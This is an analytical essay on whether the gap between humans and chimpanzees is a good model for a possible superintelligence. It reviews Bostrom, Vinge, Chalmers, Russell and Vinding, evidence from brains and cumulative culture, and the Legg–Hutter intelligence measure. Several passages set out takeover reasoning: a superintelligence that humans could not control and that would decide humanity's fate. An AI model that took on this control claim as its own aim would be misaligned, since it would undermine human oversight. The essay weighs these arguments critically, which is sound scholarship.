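# Is the gap between humans and other animals a sound model for the gap between humans and a superintelligence?

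## The comparison and what is inferred from it

The animal comparison is the claim that a superintelligence would stand to humans as humans stand to some other animal, usually a chimpanzee or a gorilla. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. No AI system had met that definition by December 2026, so the comparison likens a relation nobody has observed to the observable one between humans and other animals. In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding, a critic of the comparison, writes that in its usual version the machine would be qualitatively more competent and powerful than people, and its actions would be as inscrutable to them as science and politics are to chimpanzees.

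### Statements of the comparison

The usual starting point is the statistician I. J. Good, whose definition of an ultraintelligent machine does not mention animals. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines it as a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

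The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced the comparison with animals in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He reasoned from the speed at which different creatures solve problems. Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection works, while humans can run "what if" trials in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines that ran such trials faster still would open a regime as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. He also used animals to answer Good's proviso that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Vinge wrote that it would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of "rabbits or robins or chimpanzees". He could offer only an analogy, the rise of humankind, for what would happen a month or two after the machine's arrival.

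The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, used the comparison to define superintelligence. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The mouse comparison sets how intelligent a machine must be to count as AI++, but it isn't evidence that one will exist. The reason to expect one is still Good's argument that each generation of machines can design a better one. Chalmers stated that his definition assumes that intelligence exists and can be compared between systems. Pereira (2017), in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, used the same mouse comparison and added that the definition requires a rigorously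 defined scale of intelligence, which he thought achievable.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) uses the comparison as an argument. Bostrom argues that humans owe their dominant position to capabilities of the human brain that other animals' brains lack. The fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and the fate of humankind would likewise depend on what a superintelligence did. He immediately notes one difference, which is that humans have the advantage of making the first move.

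The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who calls this worry the gorilla problem, used chimpanzees to answer an objection from Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*. Kelly had argued that intelligence has many dimensions, and that it therefore makes no sense to call a machine smarter than people. In a passage of *Human Compatible* quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, Russell replies that a machine could exceed humans on every relevant dimension, and then argues that it would not need to. His example is that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for sequences of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, humans are therefore not smarter than chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees survive only because humans allow it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares returned to the contrast in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), whose first chapter treats intelligence as the special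 power that sets humans apart from other animals.

The comparison is still in use. In *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) described a pet rabbit that accidentally bit his finger. He wrote that a tiger would have killed him, that people generally keep pets smaller and weaker than themselves for this reason, and that they have never before had to apply this principle to intelligence. He granted that no single measure of intelligence is beyond dispute. His version is unusual in that the animal stands for the machine and the tiger is dangerous because of its strength.

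A study of the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews, gives a rough idea of how often people argue this way. In *Why They Disagree*, first posted in December 2025 and since revised, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to extract the reasoning about AI risk from episodes released between April 2018 and March 2026. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 of them pessimistic, and sorted the pessimistic reasoning into 32 mechanisms. One, labelled "Intelligence gap makes AI uncontrollable", has two premises: AI will surpass human intelligence, and a vastly more intelligent entity can model, predict and exploit less intelligent beings. Its conclusion is that humans could not control such an AI, negotiate with it or contest it. Six chains of reasoning from four speakers fell under this mechanism, compared with fourteen chains from twelve speakers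 for the most common pessimistic mechanism, a superintelligence whose goals have no place for humans. The six chains do not necessarily mention animals, and all come from the guests of one interviewer, so the figure is better evidence of how common the argument is relative to others than of how often people make it in general.

Different authors use different animals. Vinge uses rabbits, robins and chimpanzees, Chalmers uses a mouse, and Bostrom uses gorillas. Russell quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who extended the comparison to bacteria. The choice matters a great deal for a claim about how far a machine would exceed its makers, but it hardly matters for a claim about control, since humans can destroy the habitat of either a gorilla or a mouse.

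### Three forms of superintelligence

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, presents his three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do what a human mind can do, only much faster. Bostrom's example is a computer simulation of a human brain running at ten thousand times the speed of the original. It would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any present system. It does best on problems with parts that its members can work on in parallel. An example is a planet with present-day technology and a million times the present population.

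A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in kind. Bostrom explains this form of superintelligence by comparison with animals. Its intelligence would be at least as superior to ours as ours is to that of elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees. He argues that neither slowness nor a lack of company fully explains what animals cannot do. Chimpanzees and dolphins do not approach human abilities even after intensive training by humans, and neither do ants, which live in large, well-ordered societies. Vinge had made a similar point about speed, asking whether a thousand years of "doggy living" in a dog's mind run very fast would add up to any human insight.

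Bostrom also gives an example that does not involve other animals. People with congenital amusia cannot recognise simple tunes but perform normally in most other respects. Some human talents therefore depend on specialised circuits as well as on general processing power, and there may be further talents for which no human has the circuits.

The comparison therefore fits one of the three forms much better than the other two. A sped-up human is no different in kind from an ordinary one, and Chalmers did not count greater speed alone as greater intelligence.

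### Five inferences

According to the cognitive scientist Dedre Gentner, once people have matched the structure of two cases, they carry over to the less familiar case whatever else belongs to that structure in the familiar one. Gentner stresses in *Analogy* (2025) that these inferences are not guaranteed to be correct and that people have to evaluate them afterwards. Writers draw at least five such inferences from the animal comparison.

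- The ranking claim: one can order animals, humans and machines by how intelligent they are.
- The distance claim: the step from humans to superintelligence could be as large as the step from chimpanzees to humans, or larger.
- The opacity claim: humans could neither predict nor understand a superintelligence.
- The suddenness claim: machine capability could jump because human capability did.
- The control claim: the more intelligent party will decide the fate of the less intelligent one.

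Different authors rely on different items on this list. Chalmers's definition of AI++ uses ranking and distance and leaves the rest open. Bostrom uses gorillas, and Russell chimpanzees, to support the control claim. Vinge's appeal to the rise of humankind suggests both suddenness and opacity. Vinding objects that the comparison leads people to underestimate how much they could understand of a future machine, and to overestimate the chance that a single AI system will race ahead of the rest of the world. He also mentions the best-known form of the distance claim, a scale like the one Yudkowsky has drawn, which puts Einstein just above the village idiot and future machines far above both.

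The distance claim presupposes an order, because a gap has a size only between points on some scale. The converse does not hold. Chalmers's threshold for AI++ amounts to an inequality, in which *I* stands for a measure of intelligence:

*I*(machine) − *I*(best human) ≥ *I*(best human) − *I*(mouse)

Suppose the mouse scores 1, the best human 10 and the machine 15. The machine is 5 points above the human and the human is 9 above the mouse, so the machine's lead is too small to qualify. Squaring every score keeps the order the same but changes the values to 1, 100 and 225. The machine is then 125 points above the human and the human is 99 above the mouse, so the machine qualifies. Someone who knows only the order cannot tell which answer is right.

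Simpler examples show that, in other pairs of claims, one can be true without the other. A machine could outdo every living mathematician by an enormous margin and still write out each proof in steps that a student can check. The distance would be large, but people would still understand what the machine had done. Machines could also reach Chalmers's threshold over three centuries, improving slightly each year, which would support the distance claim without any jump. Conversely, there would be a jump without a large distance if a single round of training lifted a system from the level of a chimpanzee to just above the best human and progress then stopped.

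The claim about control can be false even when the claims about ranking and distance are true. A system might be far more capable than any person and yet only answer questions, without having aims of its own or any means of acting on the world. Three of the podcast guests in the study by Koçak and colleagues argued that intelligence and autonomy are separable, and that the danger lies in losing control, whatever the level of intelligence. Another guest assumed an astronomical difference in capability but drew the opposite conclusion about control, arguing that beings so far apart would have no conflicting interests and so nothing to fight over. A less intelligent animal can also have control over a person, as when Smith's tiger, shut in a room with its owner, decides the owner's fate.

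An objection to one of the five may therefore leave the others unaffected. For example, Kelly denied that a single ranking exists, but Russell uses chimpanzees to show that one species can hold power over another whether or not the two can be ranked.

### How to judge an argument from analogy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the basic form philosophers use for such arguments. A source case resembles a target case in certain known respects, and the source has some further feature, therefore the target has that feature too, or one like it. The conclusion never follows with certainty, and its support ranges from strong to very weak.

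Two of the encyclopedia's examples show how arguments from analogy can differ in strength. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid observed that the other planets, like the Earth, orbit the sun, receive its light and turn on an axis, and that several have moons. He thought it "not unreasonable" that they too might have inhabitants. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing meperidine, a synthetic compound similar in structure to morphine. The drug made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that it might also share morphine's narcotic effects, and later tests on animals and humans confirmed that it was an effective painkiller. Reid listed more similarities, but a drug's structure has a good deal to do with its effects on the body, and it is much less clear how having moons bears on whether a planet has life.

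The philosopher Mary Hesse introduced terms for this difference. She put the two cases in adjacent columns and called the likenesses and differences between the columns horizontal relations. She called the relations within a column, such as the one between a drug's structure and its effects, vertical. Hesse held that a good analogy needs a causal vertical relation in the source, and that no known difference may remove an essential part of that cause from the target. The philosopher Paul Bartha thought that even this account relied too much on the horizontal relations. *Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme* describes his "articulation model", which focuses on the kind of link between the shared properties and the projected one. Under this model, an arguer must state that link for the source, and there must be some prospect that the same kind of link holds in the target.

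How strong an analogy must be depends on what it is used to show. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two senses in which an analogy can make a conclusion plausible. In the first, the similarities raise the probability of the conclusion. In the second, they show only that the conclusion is credible enough to investigate. The distance claim, which uses "could", needs less support from the analogy than the control claim, which uses "will".

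Set out in two columns, the animal comparison looks like this.

| | Source: humans and chimpanzees | Target: superintelligence and humans |
|---|---|---|
| Likenesses | Humans outperform chimpanzees on a wide range of cognitive tasks | A superintelligence outperforms humans in virtually all domains, by definition |
| | Both parties depend on the resources of one planet | Both parties would at first depend on the resources of one planet |
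| Differences | Chimpanzees did not design humans | Humans would design the machine, or its ancestors |
| | Chimpanzees have no symbolic language and no science | Humans have both, including sciences of mind and computation |
| | Natural selection shaped human brains | Engineers build and train machines |
| | Humans built up their technology over thousands of years | A machine could start with the record of that technology |
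| Features to carry over | A large step in intelligence separates the two | A step as large, or larger, is possible |
| | Chimpanzees cannot follow human science or politics | Humans could neither predict nor understand the machine |
| | Human capability rose fast by the standards of evolution | Machine capability could jump |
| | Humans decide whether chimpanzees survive | The machine would decide whether humans survive |

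The ranking claim is not listed separately among the features to carry over because the first likeness already contains it. Anyone who says that the machine exceeds humans as humans exceed chimpanzees has assumed that "exceeds" means the same thing in both columns. This likeness also differs from Schaumann's, because he found his by watching mice, whereas a superintelligence is superior to humans by definition.

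The vertical relations still have to be established, and each inference needs its own. For distance, one large step shows that minds can differ by that much, but expecting a second step also requires a reason to think there is room for it above the human level. The inference about opacity depends on why chimpanzees fail to understand people. If they fail simply because they are less intelligent than people, humans would likewise fail to understand a superintelligence. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Vinding quotes, suggests a different cause in the case of goldfish, which seem incapable of any abstract comprehension, a limitation humans do not share.

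Bostrom does give a cause for human dominance over other animals, which he attributes to capabilities of the human brain. Vinding attributes much of it instead to cumulative culture, the knowledge and technique that each generation inherits and improves. The suddenness claim depends on the same dispute, because a change inside individual brains would give more reason to expect a sudden jump from an improved machine design than a slow accumulation of shared knowledge would. On both claims, then, the two sides disagree first about what made humans so much more capable than chimpanzees.

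## What made humans so much more capable than chimpanzees

Humans and chimpanzees descend from a common ancestor that lived about 6 million years ago. Human brains have since grown to roughly three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and humans now have languages, laboratories and power stations. Bostrom attributes this gap in capability mainly to better individual brains. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, the best-known defender of the rival explanation, attributes it mainly to culture. He argues that comparatively small changes let people learn from one another well enough for knowledge to build up over generations.

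### Brain size and neuron counts

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, against an estimated 28 billion in a chimpanzee and 33 billion in a gorilla, according to *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* Total neuron count is a poor guide to capability when the species are distantly related. An elephant has about 251 billion neurons, but only 5.6 billion of them are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that handles much of perception and planning. *The uniqueness of the human brain* gives an average of 16 billion cortical neurons for humans, and *The elephant brain in numbers* gives about 8 billion for chimpanzees. By these figures, humans have about three times as many neurons as chimpanzees overall but only about twice as many in the cortex.

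The extra neurons do not seem to have gone mainly to one region. *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons* (2016) found that the prefrontal region, at the front of the brain and long the favourite candidate, holds about 8% of cortical neurons in humans and in other primates alike. This fits the view in *The remarkable, yet not extraordinary, human brain as a scaled-up primate brain* (2012). Neuron counts leave out how neurons connect, which could differ a great deal between species. Counts also vary among people: one study reviewed in *The uniqueness of the human brain* found between 7.2 and 14.4 billion cortical neurons in different individuals, a twofold range as wide as the average difference between humans and chimpanzees. The number of cortical neurons therefore cannot by itself explain why humans have science and chimpanzees do not.

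### The same tests for children and apes

*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) compared 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees aged 3 to 21 in African sanctuaries, and 32 orangutans in Indonesia on the same 16 tasks. If a larger brain simply improves every mental operation, the children should have led by a similar margin on all the tasks. If humans instead evolved special skills for taking part in a culture, the children should have led on social tasks and matched the apes on physical ones.

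The physical tasks involved tracking hidden rewards, comparing quantities and working out causes. The social tasks involved copying a solution, communicating with an experimenter, and judging what someone was looking at or trying to do. The table gives the percentage of correct responses.

| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Reaching a reward with a stick | 23 | 74 | 38 |
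| Finding a reward from the noise it makes | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Judging gaze and intentions | 65 | 40 | 36 |

Herrmann and colleagues took this as strong support for specialised social skills and as no support for a general advantage. The overall pattern supports their interpretation, but the details are less clear. The social score is the average of three scales, one of which consists only of the copying task, with three trials. Without it, the children average about 69% and the chimpanzees about 49%, so the gap shrinks from 38 points to 20. The children also led on all three causal tasks that did not require them to use a tool, by 16 points on average. Herrmann and colleagues grant that the distinctive human ability may be a grasp of unobserved causes in general, including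 other people's mental states. That would be an advantage in individual reasoning, though a narrower one than better memory and faster learning in general.

Guessing also shrinks the differences in the physical scores. On a two-choice task, someone who knows half the answers and guesses the rest will score 75% on average, while someone who knows none will score 50%, so a real difference of 50 points is measured as 25. Most of the physical tasks allowed lucky guesses, but most of the social ones did not. This can hide a modest physical advantage for the children, but it is unlikely to hide one as large as their lead in copying.

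The effect of age is harder to interpret. The experiment used toddlers to study human minds before schooling, and the two-year-olds handled objects about as well as chimpanzees with an average age of ten. An adult human would do far better. Some of that improvement comes from brain growth and some from learning from other people, and a test at a single age cannot separate the two.

The most famous case of chimpanzees beating adult humans is a memory experiment. Inoue and Matsuzawa taught chimpanzees the order of the numerals 1 to 9 on a touch screen (*Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*, 2007). In the hardest version, five numerals appeared at scattered positions for as little as 210 milliseconds before white squares covered them, and the subject had to touch the squares in numerical order. A young male called Ayumu outperformed all nine university students. His accuracy hardly fell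 as the display time shortened, while theirs fell steeply. His mother, Ai, did worse than the average student.

But Ayumu had practised for many sessions, and the students had not. *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans* (Silberberg and Kearns, 2009) put Ayumu's accuracy at about 79% for the shortest display and found that two people matched it after practice. *Do young chimpanzees have extraordinary working memory?* (Cook and Wilson, 2010) reported that two students beat him by a substantial margin after training. The evidence no longer supports the supposed chimpanzee advantage that Russell used against Kelly and that Vinding repeats in his essay. *Humans 1, Chimps 0*, by the economist Jason Collins, cites a 2022 review by Read and colleagues that puts chimpanzee working memory at about two items, the level of a four- or five-year-old child. If that is right, it favours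 the explanation based on individual brains, because a reasoner who can hold only two things in mind can combine very little.

### How culture accumulates

Henrich's explanation depends on cumulative culture. Someone stumbles on an improvement, such as a better binding for a spear, and others copy it accurately enough that it outlives its inventor. Learners tend to copy the most successful people, so good variants spread further than bad ones. The next generation starts with the improved spear and may improve it again. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes this as a ratchet because each generation's gains last long enough for the next to add to them.

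A small calculation shows why a modest change in copying could matter so much. Suppose that each generation keeps a fraction *f* of the techniques it inherits and invents *a* new ones, so that the stock *K* changes like this:

*K*(next) = *f* × *K*(now) + *a*

The stock of techniques stops growing when losses equal inventions, which happens at *K* = *a* / (1 − *f*), where *a* is the number of inventions per generation and *f* is the fraction of inherited techniques that a species keeps. If three species each invent ten techniques per generation, one that keeps half of what it inherits levels off at 20 techniques, one that keeps 90% at 100, and one that keeps 99% at 1,000. The model leaves out a lot, including the way old techniques combine into new ones, but that omission probably makes it understate the effect of retention.

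The stock can also shrink when a population is small or isolated, because it has fewer inventors and fewer skilled people to learn from. Henrich has argued that this is how Tasmania's inhabitants lost complex tools. He and the psychologist Michael Muthukrishna describe a society as a "collective brain". *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* argues that an innovation doesn't depend on a particular innovator, just as a thought doesn't depend on a particular neuron.

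A technique can improve without anyone understanding why it works. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* retells Henrich's example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide and becomes edible only after long leaching and toasting. The doses that cause harm over years are too small to taste, so a clever cook who tested each step by taste would skip some necessary steps as a waste of time and slowly poison the family. In such cases, faithful copying works better than individual reasoning. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* reviews laboratory studies in which chains of participants improved an artefact from one "generation" to the next without learning what caused the improvement, provided that they copied the successful versions.

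Individual ability still matters in this process. Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, had people and simple learning programs build virtual artefacts. Human reasoning contributed a good deal to the innovations, yet groups produced more complex artefacts than any isolated individual could in the same time. According to *Animal and human innovation*, Muthukrishna and Henrich argue that the large human brain is itself partly a product of feedback with social life and culture. The threefold difference in brain size would then be partly an effect of culture, because a bigger brain is a net benefit only when there is a lot worth learning.

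### Explorers without the culture, chimpanzees with it

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), Henrich uses cases of explorers stranded in unfamiliar country to test what human intelligence can do on its own. The best-known case is Sir John Franklin's expedition, which sailed in 1845 to look for the North-West Passage. Its members had brains as large as other people's and a strong motive to work out how to survive, but they ran short of food, and cut marks on their bones show that they resorted to cannibalism. Inuit families were able to live in the same region because they had inherited techniques for building snow houses, sewing winter clothing and hunting the local animals. The explorers failed to work out these techniques in time.

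The explorers may have been too sick to be a good test of what healthy people can invent. *Cannibalism*, a medical and legal review, lists lead poisoning from soldered food tins, botulism and scurvy among the proposed causes of the disaster. The explorers also had a culture of their own, including ships, guns and tinned food, and they had only a few years to reproduce what had taken the Inuit many generations. The episode does support the more limited claim that one generation of intelligent adults cannot quickly replace a body of inherited technique. It gives no comparison with chimpanzees, since they would also have died there.

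The complement to Henrich's test is to give human culture to an animal with a different brain. Bostrom points out that even intensive training does not bring chimpanzees near human abilities. Chimpanzees raised in human families learn a few hundred words but no grammar, although *One Biology and the Status of Humans* warns that other features of their development might explain this. *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make* reports a more controlled attempt with four adult chimpanzees at the Chimfunshi sanctuary in Zambia. People gave them information about making and using sharp stone flakes under six conditions, up to full demonstrations, and none learned to do it. The sample was small, and starting younger among humans might have helped. Still, no chimpanzee has picked up a human culture the way human infants do.

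This is a serious objection to anyone who holds that brains hardly differ. *Limits to Learning*, an online essay that applies Henrich's ideas to AI, comes close to that position. It puts the difference in individual intelligence between chimpanzees and humans at "small to none" and attributes the rest of the gap in capability to an instinct for imitation. But the ability to learn a grammar or a technique from a few examples is a feature of an individual brain, just as memory is. Henrich's explanation therefore also requires a change in the brain. He and Bostrom disagree about what kind of change it was and how much of the present gap it directly explains.

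Brains and culture each contribute much more when combined with the other, so it makes little sense to assign each a percentage of the difference. Humans without the relevant culture starve in the Arctic, and a chimpanzee raised among humans learns a few hundred words. In the calculation above, raising the share of techniques that a species retains from 50% to 99% multiplies its number of techniques by fifty, but a biologist who looked only at that fifty-fold difference would greatly overestimate how far the brains had diverged. The present gap between humans and chimpanzees similarly exaggerates how much a better brain achieves, because much of the gap developed long after human brains had reached their modern size, through the growth in knowledge and production that a later section describes.

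### What other animals can learn from each other

Until recently, many researchers held that only humans could learn from others what they could not have invented alone. Two experiments published on the same day in March 2024 challenge this view. In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024) gave 66 chimpanzees at Chimfunshi a box that worked like a vending machine. To get peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it open, put in the ball, and push the drawer shut. None managed it in three months. The experimenters then trained one female in each of the two groups, and 14 others learned the skill after watching a successful chimpanzee. The skill was still hard to learn, and one chimpanzee, Renate, watched 406 solutions and never succeeded.

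*Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (Bridges, Royka and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result in insects. To open a box and reach sugar water, a bee had to push aside a blue tab, which earned no reward, and then push a red tab. No colony without a trained bee opened a box in trials lasting 12 or 24 days. The experimenters could train demonstrators only by adding a temporary reward for the first push. Five of the 15 untrained bees that foraged alongside a demonstrator learned both steps without that extra reward.

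So copying something one could not invent does not require a human brain, or even a large one. But neither experiment shows accumulation, because the chimpanzees and bees learned a finished skill that humans had designed and did not build on it. Evidence from wild chimpanzees goes somewhat further. *“Genetic Time Machine” Reveals Complex Chimpanzee Cultures* (University of Zurich, 2024) describes how Cassandra Gunasekaram and colleagues compared genetic markers and foraging behaviour at 35 sites across Africa. Toolsets, such as a stout stick for tunnelling to a termite nest followed by a brush-tipped probe for fishing out the termites, tended to occur in populations that had exchanged migrants in the past. Sites with a complete toolset also had old genetic links to sites with only its simpler parts. This is what one would expect if chimpanzees had built the toolsets up from components and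 carried them between groups, but the researchers inferred this history from present-day patterns rather than observing it.

Whether accumulation separates human culture from that of other animals depends on how strictly one defines it. Homing pigeons find shorter routes when experienced and naive birds fly in pairs over successive generations, and *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* reproduced the effect in simulated navigators incapable of sophisticated thought. A criterion that such simple agents meet can't be what separates humans from chimpanzees. Morgan and Feldman (2024) accept this in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*. They argue that other animals accumulate changes too, but that the range of things human culture can change has no evident limit.

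The anthropologist Eli Elster illustrates the idea in The Conversation's *How are Humans Different From Other Animals?* Chimpanzees that crack nuts might learn over generations to pick better stones, but eventually they would reach the limit of what a stone in the hand can do. Adding a handle removes that limit, and the same idea can be applied to axes, spears and brushes, so one discovery opens up several new lines of improvement. Elster says that no one yet knows what in human minds makes this possible. It may turn out to be a difference in individual reasoning, which would restore some of the support that Bostrom's explanation lost to the research on culture.

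### Whether the step can happen only once

Vinding accepts that humans are very different from chimpanzees, but argues that the difference consists of two steps from zero to one. The first is symbolic language, which chimpanzees lack and which lets humans set out physics and biology. The second is building on ancestors' inventions, which chimpanzees do not do. It has taken humans from no external memory to libraries and hard disks, and from harvesting no energy beyond what they digest to harvesting hundreds of quintillions of joules a year. A future machine could extend these abilities, but it could not repeat the step from having none to having some. For example, physicists already predict the motions of the planets very accurately, so a better mind could add only a little more accuracy. Vinding concludes that a machine could not surpass humans in the way humans surpass chimpanzees.

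Recent animal research casts some doubt on the word "zero". If chimpanzees assembled their toolsets over generations, human technology is a much larger version of something that already existed in a small form, and one enlargement doesn't rule out another. Vinding could reply that a two-stick toolset is close enough to zero. His argument about language is stronger, since a chimpanzee can't state a theory with a few hundred words and no grammar.

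A more basic difficulty is that "cannot be repeated" is true of anything done for the first time. Speech already existed when people invented writing, yet writing was still a large step, and so was the printing press after it. Elster's handle is a small example of the same thing. The distance claim requires only a further step of comparable size, not a second invention of language, and candidates that also start from zero are easy to describe. For example, no human has copied a skill directly from one brain to another, but engineers can copy everything a trained neural network has learned to any number of machines. Whether this is a new kind of ability or a faster form of teaching depends on how one describes it, and Vinding gives no rule for telling the two apart.

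Vinding's argument doesn't depend on counting firsts, however. In its simpler form, the argument is that humans already understand most of what there is to understand at a basic level, so whatever remains must be smaller than what they have gained. This is plausible for planetary motion but fails for energy, his own example. Eight billion people eat roughly 30 quintillion joules' worth of food a year, so if they harvest 600 quintillion joules in total, they have increased their supply about twentyfold. The sunlight that reaches the Earth in a year carries thousands of times the present harvest. Vinding calls further growth merely quantitative, but by his own measure the increase still to come is much larger than the one he regards as unrepeatable. No such measure exists for scientific understanding, and whether there are things humans could never understand is a separate question.

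The existence of one threshold does not imply that there is another. It would count against a second only if the first were less likely to occur in a world that contained both, and there is no obvious reason to think so. *Limits to Learning* describes the history of life as a series of shifts to new ways of learning, from natural selection to learning within one lifetime and then to culture, with each shift adding to the ones before it. Earlier thresholds in that history did not rule out later ones, but this is weak evidence that the series continues, because a list made in hindsight includes only the shifts that happened.

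The calculation about techniques suggests that crossing the first threshold could even make a better mind more valuable. If every individual were ten times as inventive, each generation would add 100 techniques instead of 10. A species that keeps half of what it inherits would gain 180 techniques, from 20 to 200, while one that keeps 99% would gain 9,000. Greater individual intelligence would therefore have done little for the ancestors of humans before they could retain their discoveries, but it would do a great deal for anyone who starts with the human record, as a machine can. *Limits to Learning* replies that invention depends less on intelligence than on trial and error, which takes time however clever the inventor is. AlphaGo Zero overtook centuries of human experience at the board game Go within days, but it could generate as many practice games as it needed by playing against itself.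 Mathematics is similar, since a computer can check a proof at once. But if a medical treatment takes ten years to show its effects, even a more inventive mind would have to wait ten years for the results.

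## Whether minds can be ranked on a single scale

Calling one mind more inventive than another assumes that minds can be ranked. Herrmann and colleagues gave children and chimpanzees tests that show why this is difficult. The children copied a demonstrated solution far more often, while the chimpanzees were much better at reaching a reward with a stick, so which group did better overall depends on how much each task counts. The ranking claim is that animals, humans and machines can be ranked by intelligence despite such mixed results.

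### Minds as lists of scores

Suppose three minds, X, Y and Z, attempt two tasks, each marked from 0 to 10. An examiner combines a mind's two marks into one total by multiplying each mark by a weight and adding the results.

| | First task | Second task | Total with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Total with weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 3 | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| Y | 5 | 6 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| Z | 10 | 8 | 9.4 | 8.6 |

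X ranks above Y only if the first task's weight is more than 3/7, or about 0.43. The examiner cannot tell from the marks whether the weight should be above or below that point.

Z comes first under any positive weights because it does better than X and Y on both tasks. Decision theorists call this relation dominance. One mind dominates another if it is at least as good at every task compared and better at one or more. Changing the marking scheme may change an order based on weighted totals, but it doesn't affect dominance as long as better performances still get higher marks.

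Dominance becomes rarer as the list of tasks grows. If a coin toss decided which of two minds was better at each task, one would dominate the other on half of all two-task lists but on only one in 512 ten-task lists. Dominance on a long list therefore usually requires something that makes abilities rise and fall together, and most evidence for a single scale is evidence that they do.

### A formula for universal intelligence

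The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter looked for weights that would suit every possible agent. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn the definition into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in *E*

Here π is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing an action based on everything that has happened so far. An environment μ, such as a game of chess, responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. *E* is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. *V*(μ, π) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, and *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

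The weight 2^(−*K*(μ)) halves with every extra bit, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description. Because *E* is infinite, its members cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter justify this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Agents that expect simple patterns score higher under this weighting.

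The results are plausible in easy cases. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue earns a high reward in one fairly complex environment and very little anywhere else, so its total is low. Legg and Hutter rank it below a simple program that records which actions have brought rewards and usually repeats the best one. But nobody can calculate any agent's exact score, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program.

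A more serious problem is that the length of the shortest program depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs it. A translator program lets one machine run another's programs, so changing machines alters *K* by no more than the length of the translator. Legg and Hutter expect the translator to be short for reasonable machines. But *K* is an exponent in their formula, so a difference of 20 bits can change a weight by a factor of about a million.

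In one example from Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), an agent's first action brings either full reward forever or none. A suitable choice of machine gives this environment 99.9% of the weight, so every agent that happens to make the right first choice scores above 0.999 and every other agent scores below 0.001, whatever else it can do. Leike and Hutter also prove that for any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, some machine brings its score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

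A defender can reply that such machines are contrived and that sensible ones would give sensible rankings. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines are unnatural, but report that attempts to define a natural one have failed. Choosing a machine because it puts humans above chimpanzees would mean setting the weights to fit a ranking already decided. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects an earlier step, the use of Occam's razor as a basis for the measure.

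Dominance cannot rank agents if the list contains every environment in *E*, because Leike and Hutter prove that no agent dominates any other across that whole set. Wherever two agents act differently, a programmer can write an environment that leads up to that moment, then rewards one agent's choice forever and gives the other nothing. A human would do worse than a chimpanzee in an environment that rewarded only what that chimpanzee would do. One agent can therefore dominate another only on a limited list of tasks, and somebody has to choose the list. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence limits the list to "domains of interest".

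### Objections to the ladder

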